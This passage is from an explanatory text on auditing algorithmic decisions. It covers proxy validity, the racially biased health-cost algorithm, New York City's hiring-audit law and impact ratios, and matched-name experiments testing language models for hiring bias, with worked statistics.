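- **Convergent validity:** the figures agree with established measures of the same thing, such as a good health questionnaire.
- **Discriminant validity:** the figures do not track something else. If absences halve when the bank cuts sick pay, they partly measure what agents can afford.
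- **Predictive validity:** the figures predict related facts that did not go into them, such as later hospital treatment.
- **Hypothesis validity:** the figures support what researchers already have good reason to believe, for instance that night work is bad for health.
- **Consequential validity:** using the measure has acceptable consequences. If the bank rewards team leaders for low absence, they may press sick agents to come in, and the figures will improve as health gets worse.

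The teachers' scores do badly on several of these tests. One teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents, and lost her job. Districts often gave teachers no way to contest such decisions, and some schools began to teach to the test. But validity is a matter of degree, so the bank can still use sick days if it combines them with measures that have different weaknesses. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to a newer kind of measurement, the grading of text by language models, which a call-scoring program might well use.

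### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

A proxy is an observable quantity that stands in for a construct, and a well-known example of a poor one comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that gave the sickest people extra nursing and appointments. The patients did not use the algorithm, but its score helped decide whether they got the extra care. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores, medical records and insurance claims of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

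The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be considerably sicker than a White patient to get the same score.

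The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient would cost in the coming year, and it predicted cost well. Among the 5% with the highest scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and time off work, patients' distrust, and doctors' attitudes. Because the health system spent less on equally sick Black patients, an accurate prediction of cost understated their illness.

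Three results from the study are easy to confuse. In a simulation, the researchers swapped healthier White patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. In new models the researchers trained on the hospital's own data, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. Finally, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients nationally and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting an index of health and cost together cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

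Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if enrolment had been random among patients with similar scores. This difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers showed that a better target changes who gets selected, but they did not measure how much healthier the newly selected patients would become. Everyone involved assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme, and the researchers did not test this.

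*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool that researchers tested in 2025 on 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, to see whether it could identify cost as the biased target before anyone built a full model. Leaving race out of an algorithm doesn't necessarily prevent bias. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, a score without race underestimated the risk of Black participants, partly because their recorded family histories were less complete. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (Nakagomi, 2026) describes a feedback loop that a single check would miss. Patients whom the algorithm passes over get less care and so cost less, and when the developer retrains the algorithm, their low costs seem to confirm their low scores.

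A federal rule in the Federal Register (2024) now prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". Covered health providers had to make reasonable efforts to identify their uses of such tools by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* described the government's enforcement plans as unclear. In October 2025, a court struck down the parts of the rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The other provisions, including the one on decision tools, remain in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

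### Outcomes at work and in hiring

Employers hold a good deal of data on some outcomes and almost none on others. The times below are rough.

| Outcome | What records can show | What only the person can report | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and its variability | Hourly pay, weekly totals, swings between weeks | Whether a bad week meant an unpaid bill | One payday for a cut, several months for variability |
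| Injury | Accident reports, compensation claims | Pain that people work through, accidents they did not report | At once for accidents, months or years for repetitive strain |
| Stress | Absences and resignations, as rough proxies | Whether the job demands more than they can cope with, the subject of job strain scales | Weeks, with illness following later |
| Autonomy | How often staff refuse a task, override the software or swap a shift | Whether they feel in control and would dare to refuse | Days or weeks |
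| Dignity | Complaints, the wording of automated messages | Whether they feel that the employer treats them as a person | At first contact, though feelings may change |
| Privacy | What the system collects, who opens it, how long it is kept | What they stopped saying or doing because of it | At once for collection, possibly years for a leak |
| Chance of appeal | Number of appeals, waiting times, decisions reversed | Whether they knew they could appeal or feared reprisals | Months, since a decision has to come first |
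| Getting a job | Interviews and offers | What a rejected applicant did next, unless tax records show it | Weeks for the decision, years for a career |

A bank that evaluates its program after three months will probably notice a pay cut but miss a repetitive strain injury. Records can also be ambiguous. If the bank reverses only 2% of the scores that agents appeal, the scores may be accurate, or the managers who hear the appeals may rarely admit a mistake.

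Self-reports can be misleading, because agents may give safe answers if they think their team leader will read them, and may get used to treatment they would once have resented. They made up 17.3% of the measures that Rismani and colleagues found, and included scales of perceived control and of feeling less than fully human. The researchers had trouble linking these measures to particular harms, but warn that ignoring self-reports could mean missing harm altogether. There is hardly any other way to measure effects on dignity, because a polite message and an insulting one can lead to the same pay and shift.

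Answering some questions requires data that no employer has. Nakagomi recommends using administrative records to measure employment and income, and independent studies that follow the same people for years to measure effects on health. Such studies usually require academic researchers, who can also keep studying an agent after she leaves the bank.

### Combining gains and losses

An evaluator will usually find that some people gained and others lost. Suppose a bank with 100 agents is choosing between two programs for setting pay. Compared with the current system, Program A would give 90 agents £20 more a week and 10 agents £60 less. Program B would give 60 agents £20 more and 40 agents £5 less. Four common rules do not all rank the two programs in the same order.

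| Rule | Program A | Program B | Better program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change | +£12 | +£10 | A |
| Share made worse off | 10% | 40% | A |
| Change for the worst-off group | −£60 | −£5 | B |
| Severity-weighted average, with losses over £50 counted three times | £0 | +£10 | B |

The last rule multiplies each agent's change, dᵢ, by a weight, wᵢ, before averaging over all n agents:

(1/n) Σ wᵢdᵢ

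If large losses have a weight of w and everything else has a weight of 1, Program A scores 18 − 6w and Program B scores 10, so B scores higher whenever w is more than 4/3. The bank therefore doesn't need an exact weight. It only needs to decide whether losing £60 is more than a third worse, pound for pound, than losing £5, which is almost certainly true for an agent who has to pay rent.

The third rule depends on what "worst-off" means, which in the table is the group that loses most. If the ten agents who lose £60 under A are the best paid in the office, and the £5 losses under B fall on the lowest paid, an evaluator who puts the lowest paid first would choose A.

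The second rule is the hardest to apply to real data because it depends on how each agent's outcome changed, and a trial gives only averages. Pay is a partial exception. The bank can calculate each agent's pay for the same month's calls under both formulas, although agents might have worked differently under the other formula.

Weights can also link a model's errors to their consequences. In *Impact based fairness framework for socio-technical decision making*, Brännström, Jiang and colleagues (2023) propose an "impact function", which assigns a value to each kind of right and wrong decision for each affected group. The evaluator multiplies these values by how often each kind of decision occurs. For the call centre, wrongly marking an agent as a poor performer might count as a loss of £150, and missing a real poor performer as no loss to that agent. They warn that comparing harms in numbers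 is inherently problematic, and suggest separate categories where severity differs dramatically, so that a £5 loss would never be added to a crushed hand.

No calculation can decide which rule is right, but evaluators can choose one before seeing which program it favours. *Separating facts and evaluation* (Jenkins, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) recommends first establishing the facts about a system, then judging its effects by the goals and values of the field where people use it. The bank could apply this principle by publishing every group's gains and losses along with its preferred rule, so that a union that prefers another rule could redo the ranking.

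### Interests that should not be for sale

Some critics would object to including every interest in such a calculation. Suppose the bank secretly switches on the webcams of agents who work from home, finds out who is idle, and uses the savings to raise everyone's pay by £20 a week. Agents who don't know about the cameras report no extra stress. Giving lost privacy a severity weight doesn't meet the objection, because with any finite weight, a large enough pay rise would still outweigh the loss, even though the agents never had the chance to refuse the exchange.

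An evaluator can treat freedom from covert surveillance as a constraint that no benefit to anyone can override. She first rules out any program that violates it, then compares the remaining programs by their gains and losses. This approach is a version of the entitlement view.

An absolute constraint against secret monitoring can give bad results in unusual cases. A hospital, for example, may need a hidden camera for a week to find out who is stealing morphine. This suggests a constraint with narrow exceptions, written down in advance, rather than a return to weighing benefits against harms in every case. A worker alone in a cold store may be glad of a device that tracks her location, but this needs no exception, because she knows about the device and can judge for herself whether the protection is worth it. An employer who is monitoring ordinary performance can tell the staff. If the monitoring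 works only as long as they don't know about it, they would probably have refused it.

A constraint still requires evidence that the employer has respected it. A survey can't provide that evidence here, because agents can't report cameras they don't know about, so someone has to inspect what the software collects.

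## Selection rates: the arithmetic and record of hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that screen applicants with certain kinds of software to pay for a yearly outside audit and publish the results, which show how often people of each sex and race get through. The arithmetic is decades older than the software and requires only a calculator.

### The four-fifths rule

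Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply to a company, and its screening program selects 120 of the men and 72 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 30% for men and 24% for women. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, so the women's ratio is

0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80

US federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines in 1978. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact (also called disparate impact), meaning that a hiring method puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. This company narrowly passes, since the ratio would have been 0.79 if the program had selected 71 women.

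The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces many federal laws against discrimination at work, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but an employer may still have discriminated even if its ratio is high.

One weakness of the rule is that it ignores the number of applicants. A significance test shows how easily chance could have produced the gap if men and women really had the same prospects. The program selected 192 of all 700 applicants, so the overall rate p is 27.4%, and the test statistic is

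z = (0.30 − 0.24) / √[p(1 − p)(1/400 + 1/300)] ≈ 1.76

By convention, a gap is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96. This gap isn't, since chance alone would produce one at least this large, in either direction, about 8% of the time. If 4,000 men and 3,000 women applied and the rates stayed the same, the ratio would still be 0.80, but z would rise to 5.57, and chance would no longer be a believable explanation.

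The rule can therefore mislead in both directions. An employer that selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.60 and fails, although chance often produces such a gap. An employer that selects 50,000 of 100,000 men and 48,000 of 100,000 women has a ratio of 0.96 and passes, but its z is about 8.9, so the gap is almost certainly not due to chance.

### What New York City requires

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes New York City's Local Law 144 as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) lists the conditions for a tool to be covered. The tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, help to screen people for a job or promotion, and "substantially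 assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules interpret the last condition narrowly. A tool meets it only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

An employer with such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor computes the share of each group that the tool selected or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scored above the median of the whole sample. The auditor then divides each group's share by the highest group's share, comparing groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The auditor can leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The employer must post a summary on its website, including the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and must notify candidates that it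 will use the tool.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The rules also leave auditors to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Auditors can exclude data from particular periods if they disclose the exclusion.

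In practice, the employer decides whether the law applies. Two companies can use the same program on similar applicants, and only the one that gives the score the most weight needs an audit. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, an employer can properly consider itself exempt if human managers play the predominant role in its decisions. An applicant cannot check how much weight a manager gave the score.

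### What an impact ratio leaves out

An impact ratio compares a program's selection rates for women and men, but it doesn't show how the program compares with what it replaced. If the company's recruiters used to select 30% of men and 18% of women, their ratio was 0.60, so the program has improved women's chances relative to men's even though its own ratio is only 0.80. Wright and colleagues note that no law requires employers to disclose the bias of their human reviewers, so applicants can't make this comparison.

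The ratio also depends on who applies. Suppose the wording of the job advertisement discourages 60 of the 300 women from applying, and the program would have rejected all 60. It now selects 72 of 240 women, or 30%, and the ratio rises from 0.80 to 1.00, although the number of women who get interviews hasn't changed.

The city's audits also do not cover age or disability. In 2023 the EEOC settled what Wright and colleagues call the first case of algorithmic hiring bias, which concerned a system that automatically screened out older applicants. That system could have had perfect ratios in an audit by sex and race.

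For tools that give scores, comparing the shares of men and women who score above the median can hide a gap among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit's ratio is 1.00. But the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men. That means 15% of the men and 5% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting disparities across the whole range of scores, since employers set different cut-offs.

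The data may not come from the employer that posts the audit. The law allows auditors to pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so in theory an employer could post an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had probably all posted results from the same analyses of tools from HireVue, which sells interview and assessment software. If there are too few real records, the auditor can use test data instead, as 16% of the audit reports did. Some of these audits used scores from a random-number generator, which can't show how a tool treats people.

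Many applicants also don't state their sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues show how much this could matter by calculating bounds. If the program selected s of the a applicants known to belong to a group, and another x applicants are of unknown sex, the group's true selection rate must lie between

s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

If 72 of 300 women were selected and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown, the women's selection rate could be from 21% to 35%. If the men's rate stays at 30%, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's could be from 0.69 to 1.16.

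Of the published audits, 83% lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Among the audits that disclosed how many, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80 in the worst case, where everyone with missing data belonged to the same group. The figure fell to 28% when applicants with missing data were divided among groups in the same proportions as the other applicants.

### Equal selection rates or equal error rates

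The most common objection to impact ratios is that they ignore whether the rejected applicants could have done the job. An evaluator who knows who was qualified can instead compare error rates, such as the shares of qualified men and qualified women whom the program rejected. The table covers the same 700 applicants under two assumptions about how many of the men were qualified. In both cases, everyone the program selected was qualified.

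| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 400 | 300 |
| Selected | 120 (30%) | 72 (24%) |
| Case A: qualified | 200 | 120 |
| Case A: qualified but rejected | 80 (40%) | 48 (40%) |
| Case B: qualified | 160 | 120 |
| Case B: qualified but rejected | 40 (25%) | 48 (40%) |

A bias audit would publish the same figures for both cases, including an impact ratio of 0.80. But in Case A, qualified men and women have the same 60% chance of an interview, and the selection rates differ only because a larger share of the men are qualified. In Case B, a qualified man has a 75% chance and a qualified woman has a 60% chance.

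To equalise the selection rates in Case A, the company could interview 18 more qualified women. It would then select 30% of each sex, but 75% of the qualified women and only 60% of the qualified men. This conflict is general. Let q₁ and q₂ be the qualified shares of the two groups, and suppose the program selects qualified people at rate t and unqualified people at rate f, whatever their group. The gap between the groups' selection rates is then

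(q₁ − q₂)(t − f)

This is zero only if the groups are equally qualified or the program selects qualified people no more often than unqualified ones. Otherwise, the employer can't have both kinds of equality.

An audit can compare error rates only after somebody decides who was qualified, even though equal error rates may seem the fairer standard. Employers see how people perform only after hiring them, so nobody knows how many of the rejected women would have done well. If managers also underrate the women they hire, a program trained on those ratings could repeat the mistake and still show equal error rates. The ratings would then mismeasure qualification in the same way that the cost of care mismeasured illness.

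The best defence of the impact ratio is that it requires no data on later performance. It is also cheap to calculate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software their auditing firm built to automate the city's calculations, though they also list problems with the law's data requirements and the groups it covers. A common formula should make results comparable, but in practice it has done so only partly. The law requires auditors to divide by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of audits. It makes sense to use the ratio as a first check, then compare error rates when it is low, if there is credible evidence of who could do the job.

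### What employers published

About four months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required audit reports and candidate notices as job seekers would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list made up mainly of companies that had hired Cornell University graduates or ranked among the country's top providers of internships. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City.

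These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. If the students found no audit, the employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may have posted the audit where they couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The students also couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

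Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published one. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

Wright and colleagues found nine impact ratios below 0.80 among 386, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. These figures are not directly comparable because the first counts ratios and the second counts audits, and a single audit can contain more than twenty ratios. Every low ratio in the later study came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex combined, rather than by sex alone.

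Some low ratios may be noise. Suppose 700 applicants divide evenly into 14 combinations of sex and race, and everyone has the same 30% chance of selection. With 50 people in each group, the highest selection rate will typically be about 41% and the lowest about 19%, so the lowest ratio will be near 0.5 even without bias. The 2% exclusion doesn't prevent this, since each group makes up 7% of the total. Larger samples would help, as would a significance test beside each ratio.

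Selective publication, however, can make published ratios look better than those of all audited tools. Auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This evidence is anecdotal, but employers have a motive to withhold poor results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for noncompliance at $547,500 a year, and a low published ratio could help applicants or regulators win a much larger case. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.80 in two demographic areas before the students started looking.

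### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which sells these audits, write only that the city found "minimal" non-compliance, which is consistent with a single problem. They add that the 17 concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting.

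The 17 were potential violations, and one company could account for several, so they do not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The 32 were also an unusual group. The city took them from lists of companies that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union already knew had published audits, so the lists left out any company that used a covered tool and published nothing.

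DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find such companies, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Even a working helpline would be of limited use to applicants who don't know that software ranked them poorly.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Its reply is weak evidence of compliance because the department had hardly looked for violations. How far the law allowed it to look is less clear. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no proactive powers of investigation, whereas Timko and Schmidt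 report the Comptroller's view that the law allows proactive enforcement.

The department has since become more aggressive in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a division for research and analytics. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions, and the firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. More staff could help the department check published audits, but the rules themselves give employers discretion over coverage. Fisher Phillips describes state bills that would narrow that discretion and let applicants sue both employers and the companies that build or sell the tools.

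New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees, a broader question than who was selected.

### Federal policy and the Workday case

The federal government is moving away from this kind of test. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw "decades-old guidelines" that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination in hiring. The description fits the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the commission also voted 2–1 in December 2026 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year.

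Neither step repeals Local Law 144, which has its own formula for the impact ratio. But the city borrows its categories of race and sex from the federal report, and employers that no longer have to count their workers by race may put less effort into recording applicants' race. Withdrawing the guidelines would also remove an official reason to treat 0.80 as a threshold, but it wouldn't prevent private lawsuits. States are adding their own duties. Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 and requires employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions, as Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain.

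The most important private lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which job applicants accuse Workday, a software company, of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. In May 2025, a federal court in California provisionally allowed applicants to pursue the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the judge later refused to dismiss claims against the company.

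On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and reject the nationwide classes the applicants want for their race, sex, age and disability claims, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. It adds that two companies built the three disputed features, using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

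The lawsuit gives developers a reason to test their tools for bias by age and disability as well as sex and race, but it has not yet resolved whether Workday's software discriminates or which statistics would prove it. New York City accepts audits that pool data across customers, but if customers configure and use the same features as differently as Workday argues, a pooled ratio may not be accurate for any of them.

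## Matched applications and field experiments in hiring

An impact ratio can't show whether a program treats equally qualified people differently, because the men and women who apply for a job differ in more than their sex. Researchers can remove those differences with a matched-application test, in which they write and send out applications that are equal except for one trait, such as the name, and compare the responses.

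### Testing employers with invented applicants

The researcher writes realistic applications with equally good education, experience and skills. She then assigns the trait being studied at random, usually by adding a name that readers associate with one group. For example, a coin toss might decide whether a former sales assistant applies as Emily or as Lakisha. Finally, she records which applications get a reply. The difference between the two reply rates estimates the average effect of the name on an employer's first response.

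Bertrand and Mullainathan ran this test in Boston and Chicago for *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent about 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to 1,300 newspaper advertisements, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names (about 9.7% compared with 6.5%). The gap was similar across occupations, industries and employer sizes. A stronger résumé helped applicants with White-sounding names more than those with Black-sounding names.

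Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American employers. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a response by 2.1 percentage points. Some companies showed hardly any gap and others a much larger one, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points between companies. The average gap between men and women was too small to distinguish from chance, but its standard deviation was 2.7 points, because some companies favoured men and others women.

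These employers responded to 23 to 25% of applications (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, 2026). The response rate for Black names was therefore roughly 0.92 times the rate for White names, which would pass the four-fifths rule. Both studies provide a human baseline for tests of software, although some of the 108 employers probably used screening software too.

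### Two results from 2024

Researchers can give a language model the same application under two names and compare its answers. Many teams have run such tests, and their results conflict.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. According to *BiasLab* (2026), the models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases and never favoured Black men's names over White men's. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gaebler and colleagues (2024) found moderate disparities by race and sex when they had language models assess applicants for teaching jobs.

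The two results conflict less than they appear to. The 85% figure measures how often White names came out ahead, while "moderate" describes the size of a gap. A model that put White names slightly ahead in 85 of 100 comparisons would get the same figure as one that put them far ahead. A model must also separate nearly equal applicants when it ranks them, but it can give both the same mark when it scores them one at a time.

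A later experiment suggests that this choice of method matters a good deal. Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Asking the model to rank applicants rather than rate them had about as large an effect as the applicants' apparent group.

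### Newer models and other outputs

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) closely followed Kline and colleagues' design. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The researchers told each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to whether it would offer the candidate a phone interview, considering one candidate at a time.

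Only pairs with different answers reveal a preference. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate got a yes, and c the number in which only the Black-named candidate did. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, b was 953 and c was 443, so the gap in favour of White names was

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether chance could have produced such an uneven split:

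χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) ≈ 186

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The gap almost equals the headline result of Kline and colleagues' experiment, but Gao and colleagues compare it with the 1.6-point gap they say that experiment found within employers.

None of the 13 models later than GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, even after a correction for testing many models. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that later training by developers reversed the bias, but they didn't test this explanation and tested only one model from 2023. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-5 models, so an employer who leaves it on may get different answers.

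Other work partly supports the reversal. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic context to the prompt produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. Instructions to avoid bias did not prevent these gaps. In another study that Keita and colleagues cite, a GPT model that scored about 361,000 résumés gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones.

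In their own experiment, by contrast, Keita and colleagues found that models favoured men when estimating salaries. They turned each of 2,484 anonymised résumés into 12 versions, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary for each version. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8%. An employer who used a model first to choose whom to call and then to set pay could therefore favour women when making calls but offer men higher salaries.

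The male and female versions also used different wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. A smaller test on 300 résumés separated the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns. Masculine wording raised the estimate in every case. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

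Testing a résumé without a name can reveal effects that a comparison between groups would miss. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with nameless ones. Adding either a male or a female name lowered one model's rating of an underqualified applicant and raised another model's rating of a well-qualified applicant. Comparing only the male and female versions could have suggested that the name made no difference.

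Researchers can also vary who wrote the application. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) uses 2,245 résumés that people wrote before generative AI became widespread to test whether models favour their own versions over equivalent ones by people or other models. It reports the first evidence that such a preference can distort hiring evaluations. Applicants who happen to use the employer's model would have an advantage over those who write their own résumés, and an audit by sex and race could easily miss this. The test is fair only if the AI-written version adds no qualifications, and even then the model may be favouring clearer writing as well as its own style.

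### What else a name can change

A matched-application test measures the effect of a name. To call this the effect of race, the researcher has to assume that the name signals nothing else that affects the result. Keita and colleagues point out that names also carry information about education, income and citizenship. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers in their experiment inferred social class from the names, but a language model might still do so.

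Models introduce a further problem because they split text into fragments, and unfamiliar words into more fragments than familiar ones. Among the names used in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), the model split 16 of the 18 Black-associated names but only 8 of the 18 White-associated ones. A researcher could therefore mistake a model's reaction to the splitting for a reaction to race. The study also paired Emily with invented names such as Zephyrox, which have no link to any ethnic group.

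Using many names makes it less likely that a single name skews the results. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex, and gives men and women of the same race the same surnames. But more names don't help if all of a group's names skew the results in the same way. Names also can't substitute for every other sign of group membership. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. The choice of cue could change both the size and the direction of the measured bias.

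A model may not infer the group a résumé is meant to signal. Keita and colleagues checked this with 504 of their résumés. Four models almost always identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions correctly, but they identified only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the White ones, mostly because they answered that the group was unclear. For these models, the experiment may have compared applicants from an identifiable group with applicants of no particular background.

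A lawyer who wants to prove racial discrimination needs to know why the model gave Lakisha a lower score. The test can establish that her name harms her even if the reason is unknown, because she loses the interview whether the model reacted to her race, her presumed income or the spelling of her name.

### What recruiters do with a recommendation

None of these tests shows who gets a job, because a recruiter may follow the model's recommendation, ignore it or correct it. Suppose a model recommends 60% of White applicants and 50% of equally qualified Black applicants. If recruiters interview a share *a* of the people it recommends and a share *b* of the rest, whatever their race, the gap in interview rates is

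(0.60 − 0.50) × (a − b)

If recruiters interview everyone the model recommends and nobody else, the gap remains 10 points. If they interview 80% of the applicants it recommends and 30% of the others, the gap halves to 5 points. If they ignore the recommendations, they interview recommended and other applicants at the same rate, and the gap disappears. Recruiters who themselves prefer White applicants could widen the gap beyond 10 points, and recruiters who suspect the model of bias could reverse it.

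According to BiasLab, *No Thoughts Just AI* found that people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without AI, they chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates. This is strong evidence that a person in the loop doesn't reliably remove bias, although 90% is the highest figure, not the average.

AI recommendations can also reduce bias. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that evaluators working alone rated women lower than men, and that showing them the applicants' AI scores closed the gap. The outcome depends on how the AI's bias compares with the recruiter's. Overriding a program doesn't always improve hiring. In a study by Hoffman and colleagues, managers who overruled a job test hired people who left sooner than those the test would have chosen. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka,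 Palikot and colleagues, 2025) summarises this result, along with Cowgill's finding that a résumé-screening program chose better than human reviewers and gave more interviews to unconventional candidates.

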